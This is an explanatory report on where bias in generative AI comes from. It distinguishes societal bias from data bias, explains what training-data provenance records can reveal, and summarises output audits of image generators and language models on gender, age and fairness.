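# Societal bias and data bias in generative AI, and what training-data provenance can do about them

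## How a generative model is trained and where bias can enter

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Developers build them by collecting enormous amounts of human-made material, mostly from the web, and adjusting a mathematical model until its output resembles that material. Further training turns the model into a product that answers questions and follows instructions.

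The output of a generative model can lean in one direction. An image generator asked ten times to draw an engineer might draw nine men, and a chatbot asked whether a certain government treats its critics fairly might give an answer that reads like that government's own press releases. Knowing where the training data came from may help correct such a skew, but that depends a good deal on which stage in the making of the model produced it. A list of the websites a model was trained on cannot explain a skew that came from the people who rated its answers.

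### What counts as bias

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, which excludes random error. A loaded coin departs from the standard set by fair coins, and a referee who favours one team departs from the norm of impartiality. Kelly acknowledges that this definition seems to include people nobody would call biased, such as someone who always mispronounces the same word. A reviewer of the book added the example of a referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams equally often.

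A workable definition of bias in a generative model is a systematic skew that someone has reason to object to. The condition that someone has reason to object matters because models have many harmless skews. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) warn in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* that tests for stereotypes can flag fairly neutral facts, such as a population's high rate of lactose intolerance. The condition also means that people can disagree about which skews are biases. Someone who wants pictures of engineers to match today's workforce will object to different sets of pictures than someone who wants them to show a profession open to anyone.

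The complaint about the engineer pictures concerns how a model depicts a group. Researchers call this representational harm, which *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) defines as denigrating or stereotypical representation of certain groups. Leaving a group out entirely can also do harm. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes this from erasure, where the group appears but with the symbols of another, usually dominant, culture. If an image generator gave every bride in the world a white dress, that would be erasure.

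The question about the government raises a different complaint, about slanted opinion. An answer can depict nobody unfairly and still push one side of a dispute. Another problem is unequal treatment, where a system does its job worse for some people or gives them less. For example, a chatbot might rank the same CV lower under a different name, or give poorer medical advice in Swahili than in English. Solaiman and colleagues likewise put stereotypes, cultural values and disparate performance in separate categories. Keeping these problems apart helps when reading the evidence, since a developer can fix the pictures of engineers without changing the CV ranking.

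### From people's material to a training dataset

Everything a model learns from the web was published by someone, and some people publish more than others. A government press office puts out text more often than a critic in prison. Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, so captions also affect what they learn. When a company photographs its engineers for a recruitment page, whoever writes the caption decides whether the word "engineer" appears next to the picture.

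Developers next collect the training data. *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers (Barolo, 2026), names Common Crawl as one of the main sources for language models. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of public web pages. Developers add computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia.

Developers train models on only part of the text they collect. They curate it, which means choosing, filtering and weighting the material that goes into a training dataset. Commercial developers seldom describe their curation in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every step behind the institute's language model of the same name. They began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed spam and adult sites using a blocklist, then documents that were too short,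 too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and then documents without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion of those, or roughly one in eighty of the original documents.

Each of these steps has an ordinary engineering reason, and each changes whose words the model learns from. After the language filter, the model's answer to a question about a government outside the English-speaking world is based on what people have published about it in English. After deduplication, a news agency report that 500 newspapers reprinted word for word counts about once instead of 500 times.

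The team also sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. A small program scored quality by how much each document resembled a set of good examples, taken from question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations, rather than a sample of ordinary web text. Filters of this kind can have unplanned social effects. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) links such filters to data in which outsiders' accounts of a group crowd out the group's own.

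Finally, developers decide how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures, tested them on tasks including arithmetic, coding and question answering, and calculated which mixture should do best. Web pages made up 76.1% of the resulting training text. Mathematical web pages made up only 2.56%, and reaching that share required using the source more than four times over. The team left out about two thirds of the general web documents that remained after deduplication. This kind of procedure selects for performance on the tests, and only incidentally determines how often the text mentions women engineers or quotes a government's opponents.

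### Pretraining and the frequencies in the data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. It adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

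A made-up case shows why this reproduces the frequencies in the data. Suppose that in the training text the words "The engineer opened" continue with "his" 80 times in 100 and with "her" 20 times, and ignore all other continuations. If the model gives "his" the probability *q*, its average penalty is

−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, where the model splits the two words evenly, and 0.64 at *q* = 0.95, where it nearly always produces "his". It is lowest, at 0.50, when *q* = 0.8, exactly the share in the data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the general intuition that if a simple change to the probabilities would lower the penalty (an "easy win"), training should already have made it.

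The word frequencies a model learns depend on context. The same model may produce "her" far more often after a paragraph about a women's college, because "her" is more common in such passages in the training data. The wording of a request can therefore change the output substantially, and any single percentage for how often a model portrays engineers as men depends on the prompts used to measure it.

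A model also matches the distribution of its training text only approximately. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that an exact copy would take a prohibitive amount of data. They calculate that if 20% of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, appear just once in the training text, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of such facts wrong. A model can therefore give worse answers about people and places that the web seldom mentions, even if every document about them is fair.

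To turn the learned probabilities into text, the system has to pick a token, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks. At a temperature of 1, it picks "his" 80 times in 100, as in the data. At 0.5, the calculation squares both probabilities and rescales them, which gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 in 100. If the system always takes the most likely token, it picks "his" every time. This is a simple form of amplification, meaning output that is more skewed than the training data, and it can happen even if nobody who built the model is prejudiced.

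Most image generators instead learn to turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a caption. What they produce still depends on which pictures accompany which words in the training data. If "engineer" mostly accompanies pictures of men, one should expect the output to show mostly men.

### Post-training, instructions and retrieval

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the product of pretraining a base model and notes that it is generally not yet fit for practical use. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question about a government with four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. The later training stages that shape this behaviour are called post-training.

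The developer usually begins with good example replies to sample requests, written by people or other models. The model trains on them as before, by predicting the next token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early system of this kind, used about 13,000 examples from human writers. Barolo notes that developers now often use millions, many of them machine-written. Whoever writes an example answer about a contested government has to choose a tone, and the model learns that tone along with the format.

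Next, the model produces several replies to one request, and raters say which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any reply by how much the raters would probably like it. The main model then generates more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where the main model started. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a cycle that companies repeat with fresh data. It adds that some developers use an AI model as the judge instead, which is cheaper at scale but may pass on the judge's own biases.

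A mild preference can grow large at this stage. Suppose a model gives a gentle and a critical answer about some government equally often, and raters prefer the gentle one in 60 of 100 comparisons. A standard reward model scores the gentle answer higher by ln(60/40), about 0.405. If training reaches its mathematical optimum with the drift penalty at a weight of 0.1, a common choice, the odds of the gentle answer rise by a factor of e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58, and the model gives it about 98 times in 100. Real training may stop well short of that, but the calculation shows how a skew can come from raters whose views were fairly evenly split. It is also consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' observation that this sort of tuning breaks the match between a model's probabilities and real frequencies.

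When a user types a request, commercial products usually also give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user may never see. They might ask for a varied mix of people in every picture, or for a neutral tone on politics. These instructions change the output immediately, with no new training.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. An answer about a government may then rest mainly on that day's search results. Any skew in the answer may come from what the search engine ranked first, or from which newspapers let the system read them, and may have little to do with the pretraining data.

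### What a provenance record contains

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made them, and how people selected and altered them. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for language models, uses the term more narrowly, for origin and creation only, and calls the history of later changes "lineage". Tracing bias requires both. Here is an invented record for a single web document.

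| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Website of a regional newspaper; a web crawler copied the page in November 2023 |
| Author | A state-owned news agency, whose text the newspaper reprinted |
| Date | 14 March 2021 |
| Language | English, in the agency's own translation |
| Filters applied | Passed the blocklist, length and language filters; deduplication removed 11 identical copies; topic "Politics"; quality tier 17 of 20 |
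| Licence | No licence on the page |

The origin line alone would mislead, since it points to a local newspaper, and only the author line connects the text with a government. With records like this for a whole dataset, a developer could count how much of the material on a country comes from its own state media, and could retrain with less of it. The filters line shows that eleven other copies once existed, so the report was more widespread on the web than it is in the dataset. The licence line is also relevant to bias, because a cautious developer who drops everything without a clear licence changes the mix of sources.

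Hohensinner and colleagues propose two uses for such records in work on bias. Developers could attribute a bias they have detected to particular parts of the data, and they could distinguish a bias the model inherited from the data from one that the architecture or training procedure introduced. Both uses are difficult because the parameters that training produces contain no link back to the documents. A complete record therefore shows what went into a model, but the influence of any one document on any one answer can only be estimated. Retrieval is the exception, because the system can identify the documents it has just fetched.

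Most people who study these models do not have records of the training data. Barolo sorts models by how much their makers disclose. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically share when data collection stopped and perhaps the main types of source. Makers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3, publish the parameters but need not publish the data. Only a few projects, such as Olmo, also release the training data. For the most widely used chatbots, outside researchers therefore have to infer the cause of a skew largely from the outputs.

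## How societal bias differs from data bias

If an image generator draws nine men when asked for ten engineers, one possible explanation is that most engineers are men. Another is that women make up a smaller share of the engineers in its training pictures than of the profession. The drawings look the same either way, but in the first case a generator trained on accurate data would also have drawn mostly men.

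### Three versions of the world

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, separate these explanations by comparing the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to the data. They call the gap between the first two "societal bias" and the gap between the last two "statistical bias", which this report calls "data bias". They wrote about systems that predict whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend.

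For example, a lender might have a perfectly accurate record of its applicants' incomes. If women systematically receive lower wages, the record will show that. It contains no data bias, but a model trained on it may carry the wage gap into credit decisions.

Data bias can come from sampling or from measurement. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its repayment records omit everyone it turned down. Records of past repayment also tend to cover only formal banks, so immigrants who repaid informal lenders look less reliable than they are. Web data have similar faults. People who never publish anything are missing from the sample, and a caption that reads "team member" under a photograph of a woman engineer is a measurement error.

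Societal bias and data bias can favor different groups. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, mention a comparison that found Wikipedia covered a higher proportion of notable women than of notable men. Wikipedia could still have far more articles about men if society has let more men become notable.

People often use one name for both problems. IBM's *Data bias risk for AI* (2024), an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, defines data bias as the historical and societal biases present in training data. Its example is a medical dataset that either contains few minority patients or reflects unequal care. A hospital can fix the first fault by collecting more records from minority patients. But if doctors have been giving those patients worse care, more records will only document it in greater detail. A team that doesn't distinguish the two faults could spend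 its whole budget on new records and see no improvement.

Some measures of bias likewise fail to separate societal bias from data bias. Hellström and colleagues describe a score that counts how often a dataset pairs an activity with each gender. If 70 pictures of cooking show a woman and 30 show a man, the score for women is 70/(70 + 30), or 0.7, and anything above 0.5 counts as bias. Because the score compares the data with an even split, it cannot show whether women do more of the cooking or photographers prefer to show them doing it. Finding out would require an outside figure, such as a survey of how people spend their time.

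### Adding the model's output

A generative model adds a fourth version of the world, which is its output. If each version is a percentage, such as the share of women among engineers, the total gap splits into three parts:

output − target = (world − target) + (data − world) + (output − data)

The target is the share someone decides the output should show. The first bracket is societal bias and the second is data bias. The third covers everything that happens between the dataset and the finished picture, including amplification, raters' preferences and any system prompt. The equation always holds because the world and data terms cancel out. It is useful for seeing which bracket is large.

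Here are two invented cases, in percentages of women.

| | Target | World | Data | Output | World − target | Data − world | Output − data | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 | −20 | −10 | −8 | −38 |
| Case B | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 | −20 | +10 | −10 | −20 |

In case A, every bracket contributes in the same direction, and a little over half of the total gap existed before anyone collected images.

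In case B, the dataset overstates the share of women by ten points and the model then removes ten, so the output matches the workforce exactly. Anyone who checks the pictures against employment statistics will conclude that the model is accurate. But the errors cancel only while both stay the same. Suppose the developer replaces the dataset with one that matches the workforce, at 30% women, and the model still removes ten points. The output falls to 20%, so a more accurate dataset has made the pictures less accurate. Only someone able to count the women in the training pictures could have predicted this, which is a good reason to want access to the data as well as the output.

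The figure for the world also depends on which population it describes. *Picturing Perceptions* (2026), which presents a toolkit for measuring bias in people and machines, takes its benchmarks from official statistics. In those statistics, women make up about 86.8% of registered nurses in the United States, so with a target of 50%, societal bias for American nurses is +36.8 points. A different country or decade would give a different figure, which would move points between the first bracket and the second even if the model did not change.

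Sometimes researchers have no agreed real-world figure to compare the training text with. For example, there is no agreed measure of how fairly a given government treats its critics, so they cannot calculate how far the text departs from the truth.

### What each gap calls for

Better sampling directly affects only the second bracket, though changing the data may also change what the model does with them. In case A, a perfect sample would raise the share of women in the data from 20% to 30%. The output would then rise to 22% if the model still removed eight points, or to 18% if it still kept three fifths of the women. Either way, the societal gap of 20 points would remain, because the sample would accurately record a workforce that is 30% women.

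Closing that gap in the world would take changes in areas such as schooling and hiring. A developer can offset it by collecting more pictures of women engineers than their share of the workforce would justify, or by instructing the model to vary the people it draws. In the equation, this puts a positive number in the second or third bracket to balance the negative number in the first. A dataset with 50% women has a deliberate data bias of +20 points. Mitchell and colleagues likewise suggest adjusting how data are collected or building an understanding of the bias into the model by hand, and they add that some of these problems may have no technical solution.

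Correcting bias in the third bracket requires changing the training or the way the system produces its output. If the skew comes from always picking the most likely word, the developer can have the system pick words in proportion to their probabilities. If it comes from raters, the developer can recruit different raters or give them different instructions. A more representative dataset does not directly help with either problem.

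Provenance is most useful for addressing data bias. If a record shows that one stock-photo agency supplied most of the pictures of engineers, the developer knows to check whether that agency's pictures underrepresent women. The record doesn't show what the share of women should be.

### Arrest records, where the two biases mix

Societal bias and data bias are harder to separate in arrest data. Mitchell and colleagues point out that when police patrol people of colour too heavily, a societal bias, arrest records become a biased measure of crime, a data bias.

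Suppose that 100 people commit an offence in each of two equally large districts. The police patrol one district twice as heavily, and they arrest 40 of the offenders there and 20 in the other. These figures are correct as a record of arrests, and the objection is to the policing. They contain a data bias only if someone takes them to measure crime, because they make one district look twice as criminal as the other. A language model trained on local crime reports could correctly answer which district has more arrests, and then use the same text to give a false answer about which has more crime.

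Mitchell and colleagues then imagine a perfect measure of crime. The data would have no statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect unequal social structures, and societal bias can also affect what lawmakers count as a crime. Data can in turn affect society. Hellström and colleagues describe a possible vicious circle in which a system uses arrest figures to decide where to send police, and more police then make more arrests in the same places.

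A finished dataset may not show which kind of bias produced it. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which presents a method for modelling bias, generates its test data with a simulation that Baumann and colleagues published in 2023. The original simulation had separate settings for past systemic bias and for poor-quality labels on a disadvantaged group, where a label is the outcome recorded for each person. *ProbLog4Fairness* merges the two settings because they are mathematically equivalent for labels.

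If bad record-keeping and past injustice can leave identical data, an investigator has to learn how people made the records, which is a strong argument for provenance. For the two districts, the patrol schedule would be more informative than another million arrest records.

### Whether an observed difference is real

The two-district calculation assumed that both districts had the same number of offenders. Nobody observes all offences, so anyone who works with arrest data has to make some assumption about the unobserved ones.

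In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe two opposed assumptions, with college admissions as their main example. A college wants to judge qualities such as an applicant's ability to succeed, but it sees only stand-ins such as grades and scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. "What you see is what you get" assumes that the stand-ins track the qualities closely. "We're all equal" assumes that every social group has nearly the same spread of those qualities, so a large difference between groups in the stand-ins must come from the measurement. They cite research that found that the SAT's verbal questions function differently for African-American test-takers.

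They prove that each assumption supports a different procedure. If the scores are good measures of ability, a college that treats applicants with similar scores similarly will also treat applicants of similar ability similarly. If the groups are equal, a college that gives all groups similar results will avoid discriminating between them. But if one group is better prepared for the course and the college equalises the results anyway, that group gets worse decisions than less skilled applicants from the other group. And if the scores are biased and the college trusts them, it passes the bias on.

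The college cannot settle the dispute by collecting more scores, because the dispute is about what the scores measure. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same two assumptions to reoffending, where the true rates usually cannot be measured either.

In the equation for generative models, the first assumption sets data bias to zero and treats the whole recorded difference as real, while the second treats the recorded difference as data bias. Official statistics count engineers, so pictures of engineers usually don't require a choice between the two assumptions. A choice is needed when a user asks for a picture of "a brilliant engineer" or a story set in "a dangerous neighbourhood", because official statistics don't measure qualities such as brilliance.

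Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal". Groups may differ today because of circumstances outside anyone's control, such as the quality of the local school, and a decision-maker may choose to treat them as equal for that reason. Friedler and colleagues use one label for both readings because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, think this merges two situations. They call the gap between people's innate potential and the abilities they develop "life's bias", and the gap between those abilities and how they are measured "measurement bias".

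A lending example from Reuben Binns illustrates the difference. Credit records show women repaying less often than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late, which would be measurement bias. Or women may more often be single parents and find repayment harder, which would be life's bias. A bank could correct its records in the first case, but in the second the records are right, and the bank has to decide whether to act on them.

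### Who decides how the world should be

Hertweck and colleagues also note that Mitchell and colleagues never define the world as it should and could be, and that defining it requires a theory of justice. Some differences between groups may be just. If a genetic disease is common in one population, a health service might reasonably spend more on screening that population. People can agree on the facts and still disagree about which differences are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality that people are not responsible for. Followers of the philosopher John Rawls may accept inequalities that reflect talent if they benefit the worst-off. The two groups could therefore choose different targets for the same image generator.

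In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Mike Zajko (2020) makes a broader complaint about the term "bias", which people use to mean either inaccurate or undesirable. Societal bias belongs to the second meaning, which he calls a "vast amorphous terrain". A developer can label a pattern undesirable without knowing what would be desirable. Zajko adds that talk of bias draws attention to disadvantaged people and away from the arrangements that benefit everyone else. It can also set a low standard, since a world free of bias could still have predatory lenders who target everybody equally.

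I think the criticism is largely right.

A target of 50% women does not specify whether the pictures should show those women running the project or taking notes, and it does not account for people who are neither men nor women. The equation cannot justify a target, but using it requires someone to write the target down, so that others can dispute it. The term "societal bias" remains useful for one narrow purpose, warning a developer that even the most careful sampling will not close a gap.

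### When factuality and fairness conflict

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) prove in *FACT-OR-FAIR* that there is a limit to how accurate and even-handed a model can be at once on a single question, so a developer cannot entirely avoid choosing between the two.

Huang and colleagues collected 19 statistics about the United States, including unemployment, income and life expectancy, and wrote two kinds of question about each. Objective questions ask which group has the highest or lowest rate, and have a correct answer. Subjective questions describe a situation and ask for a judgement about individuals. In one, a supermarket security guard has to decide which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. The four have randomly assigned ages, genders and races, so the model has no good basis for choosing, and they want its choices to be random.

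The factuality score is the share of answers that name the correct group. The fairness score is based mainly on entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. Entropy ranges from 0, when the model always names the same group, to 1, when it names all groups equally often.

The proof is short. Suppose there are *k* groups and the model names the correct one in a share *a* of its answers. The remaining answers are most evenly spread if each of the other *k* − 1 groups gets an equal part of them. The entropy score therefore cannot be higher than

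[−*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

With two groups, a model that is right half the time can reach an entropy score of 1. The maximum score falls to about 0.72 at 80% accuracy and to 0 at 100%. With four groups and 80% accuracy, the maximum is about 0.52.

The full fairness score has a second component, which compares a model's answers about the highest rate with its answers about the lowest. A model that answers "men" to both questions gets the maximum score on this component because it is treated as favouring neither group. A high score on either component raises the total. If a model picks the correct group out of two 80% of the time on both questions, its second score is about 0.44 and its total fairness score is about 0.84, so the total can be well above the entropy limit.

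The trade-off arises because Huang and colleagues define factuality as naming the one correct group, so an accurate answer to "Are most engineers men or women?" has to be the same every time. A generator that draws many people can be both accurate and fairly diverse. In the invented workforce with 30% women, a generator that draws 30% women is as accurate as it can be and still has an entropy score of 0.88.

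The conflict also eases when a model can distinguish the two kinds of question. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 95.56 out of 100 for factuality on objective questions about gender and 98.39 for fairness on the subjective ones. Its fairness score on the objective questions was only 3.06, which is not a flaw because a correct answer should not vary. It did worse on objective questions about race, scoring 54.62 for factuality, where guessing would give 25. The image generators scored close to chance on the objective requests, and one of them, Flux 1.1 Pro, scored 30.36 for fairness on the subjective requests about race.

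Accurate statistics about groups sometimes made the language models less even-handed in judging individuals. Huang and colleagues put true national statistics in front of subjective questions. When the question was about the highest rate, GPT-4o picked someone of the gender with that rate about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

The fairness score also has a built-in target. For race, full entropy means naming Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people a quarter of the time each, although these groups differ greatly in size in the United States. That target may be sensible when the model has to pick a suspect at random from four people, but it would be much more debatable for a picture of an American crowd.

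### Depicting the world as it is or a chosen mix

One argument for depicting the world as it is, made by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, is that some uses call for a model of how people actually write, whatever one thinks of it. A linguist who studies sexist language needs a model that has learned from it. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) argues for curating data but fully accepts Goldberg's point. It adds that faithful modelling takes more data work than developers currently do, because they would have to establish whom a collection represents. Reddit users, for example, are not a representative sample of the population.

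Another argument is that a flattering picture can hide a real problem. *Picturing Perceptions* suggests that someone who believes men and women have reached parity in professions where large gaps persist may also be biased, in a way that plays down inequality. A generator that always draws equal numbers of men and women engineers could encourage that belief. Choosing the mix of people shown can also produce historical errors, as in 2024, when Google's Gemini drew people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. It also leaves a company to decide what millions of people see, without the official statistic that outsiders could otherwise check the pictures against.

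The main argument for a chosen mix is that a system's output influences the society it depicts. Zajko argues that a system that accurately reproduces an inequality also reinforces it, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that data that encode a wage gap may help to perpetuate it. Both works are conceptual, and neither measures whether generated pictures affect decisions such as whether to study engineering. The strength of the argument depends on how large such effects are.

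Another argument is that someone who types "an engineer" usually wants a picture of one person, and a single picture cannot be 30% female. A system that always draws the most likely engineer will draw a man every time, which misrepresents the workforce more than an even split would. The request also names no country or year, so the picture has no single real workforce to match.

The case for accuracy is strongest when the user asks for a fact or names a time and place. In a picture of a German army unit in 1943 or a chart of today's engineers, replacing the real demographic mix with a chosen one would be an error. Choosing a mix is easier to justify when the request doesn't specify who to show and nobody will read the result as a statistic, as with the illustration on a careers leaflet. Users can also state the mix they want in the prompt.

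A developer who doesn't choose a mix still ends up with one. In case A, it was 12% women, well below both their share of the real workforce and the target.

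## What audits of deployed systems show

Researchers outside the AI companies can rarely see a model's training data, but anyone can ask the model for pictures and count the people in them. An output audit does this systematically. The auditor sends the model many neutral prompts, which don't mention the characteristic under study. The auditor then classifies each output and compares the totals with official statistics or human work. Of the four versions of the world in the previous section, an output audit measures the world and the output but not the data.

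In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) audited four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. They put 20 occupations into five templates, such as "a headshot of a [occupation]", and made 20 images from each prompt with each version, for a total of 8,000. A face-analysis program labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Compared with US labour statistics, the four versions underrepresented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points.

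Every step adds some uncertainty. With 100 images per occupation and version, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points, so a result of 45% men among teachers could come from a model that draws men and women equally often. One of the researchers tested the labelling program by checking 50 images by eye, and agreed with its labels on 48. The wording of a neutral prompt can also affect the result. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a test in which the image generator Midjourney drew men for 82.1% of prompts that named an occupation and 65.7% of prompts that described the same role.

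### Image generators from 2023 to 2026

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) audited three image generators using 146 professions. The researchers had a captioning program describe each picture, then counted the words for men and women. Among captions that mentioned gender, 38% described women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for OpenAI's DALL·E 2. Women made up about 47% of US workers in those professions. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) analyzed more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images and reported that women rarely appeared as doctors, lawyers or judges.

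Later audits found large differences between systems. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish workforce statistics. For occupations that are roughly gender-balanced in Finland, 48.4% of the pictures from the image generator Ideogram showed women, compared with 3.2% from DALL·E 3.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared how often commercial systems drew men in pictures of various professions with men's share of those jobs in the United States. In stereotypically male professions, the systems drew men in 93.0% of pictures, while men hold 81.1% of the jobs. In stereotypically female professions, they drew men in 22.5% of pictures, against 17.0% of jobs, and in the remaining professions in 68.3%, against 49.8%. Contreras concludes that the systems amplify occupational stereotypes, but a general shift towards men fits all three results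 better, because drawing more men in female professions weakens the stereotype. Contreras works for the company whose testing software the audit used, and obtained the labour figures by asking four language models to look them up.

At the start of 2026, Balestrio gave two commercial systems four prompts that mention no job, 400 times each (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026). Every prompt ended with the word "photorealistic". The table shows the percentage of pictures that a face-analysis program classified as men.

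| Prompt | OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| an individual | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| a person | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| someone | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 70.6 | 6.3 |

When the results from the two systems are combined, 38.5% of the people are men, a fairly mild imbalance that doesn't reflect either system alone. The program classified about 96% of the people from both systems as white.

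### Stories about talking animals

Auditors can test language models in the same way, using fictional characters instead of portraits. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story about an animal of unstated gender in up to three sentences. A typical prompt was "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". The prompts combined seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) with four settings (farm, kitchen, river and store). Each model completed every combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures, which produced 23,800 stories. The researchers chose animals because they expected that developers had already worked on how models assign gender to doctors and flight attendants, but not to animals.

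A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal. In a hand-checked sample of 200 stories, it found every female character, but a fifth of the characters it labelled female were not, so the true number of female characters may be even lower than reported.

The researchers compared the models with 1,327 people who had completed nearly the same story in an earlier survey. They saw only the river setting, so the table gives the models' river results separately. The last column is the masculine share divided by the feminine share.

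| Author of the stories | Neutral or no pronoun, % | Masculine, % | Feminine, % | Masculine per feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 36 |
| All models, all settings | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 19 |
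| All models, river only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 11 |
| People, river only | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 3 |

Across all settings, the models made the animal masculine about as often as people did. In the river stories, which are the fair comparison, they did so less often. The large difference was in female characters, who were nearly five times as common in the human stories. Just over half of the models' female characters were cats, and only 8 of 3,400 bears were female. Finkley and colleagues say the setting had no major effect, but the models' masculine share ranged from 31.6% at the river, below the human figure, to 45.8% at the store, above it.

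The survey respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, and may not write like children's authors. In 300 popular children's books, male animals appear about twice as often as female ones, according to *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026). Nield adds that 3% of the respondents used "they" for the animal. The models did so in only two stories.

The ranking of the models depends on how you treat neutral characters. If "it" is considered the fairest choice, Mistral ranks second. But Mistral wrote only nine female characters in 4,200 stories, so its gender ratio is by far the most lopsided. Olmo 3 has both the most neutral characters and a ratio close to the human one.

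In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), senior researcher Melanie Walsh hypothesizes that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. That may be right, but people also avoided gendered pronouns in 46.7% of their stories, and English speakers often call an animal "it", so the models may have learned much of the habit in pretraining. Researchers could check this with Olmo 3, whose training data are public, but this audit looked only at outputs.

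### Women's ages online and in ChatGPT's résumés

Many stereotypes have no good benchmark to check them against, but age is fairly easy to verify. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) compared the ages of men and women in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos with those in the US workforce. The study found no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce.

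Researchers searched Google for thousands of social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid people to judge the gender and age group of 657,035 faces. The judges rated the women as younger than the men. Because this could reflect the judges' own stereotypes, the researchers also used photographs of celebrities with known birth dates. In those photographs, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on the film site IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia.

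Film studios may hire women at younger ages than men, in which case part of the IMDb gap accurately records a societal bias. The comparison with the workforce is also coarse, because the government publishes ages by gender for only five broad industries, so the researchers could not check doctors or bankers individually. In sales, however, Google's pictures showed women as younger than men, although women working in the industry were older than the men in every year examined. Any collection built from such pictures therefore seems to contain data bias.

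The researchers also examined GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model whose internal word representations are open to inspection. The more strongly the model associated a category with men, the more strongly it tended to associate it with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age helped men more than women, but young women scored higher than young men.

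Unlike most audits, the résumé test needs no outside statistics. Only the name changed, so the name must have caused the difference.

Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. The résumés it writes have an age gap between women and men that the workforce does not. But to show amplification, they would have to compare the résumés with the ages of women and men in ChatGPT's training data, which OpenAI has not published. ChatGPT could have widened a gap in that data, copied it or even narrowed it.

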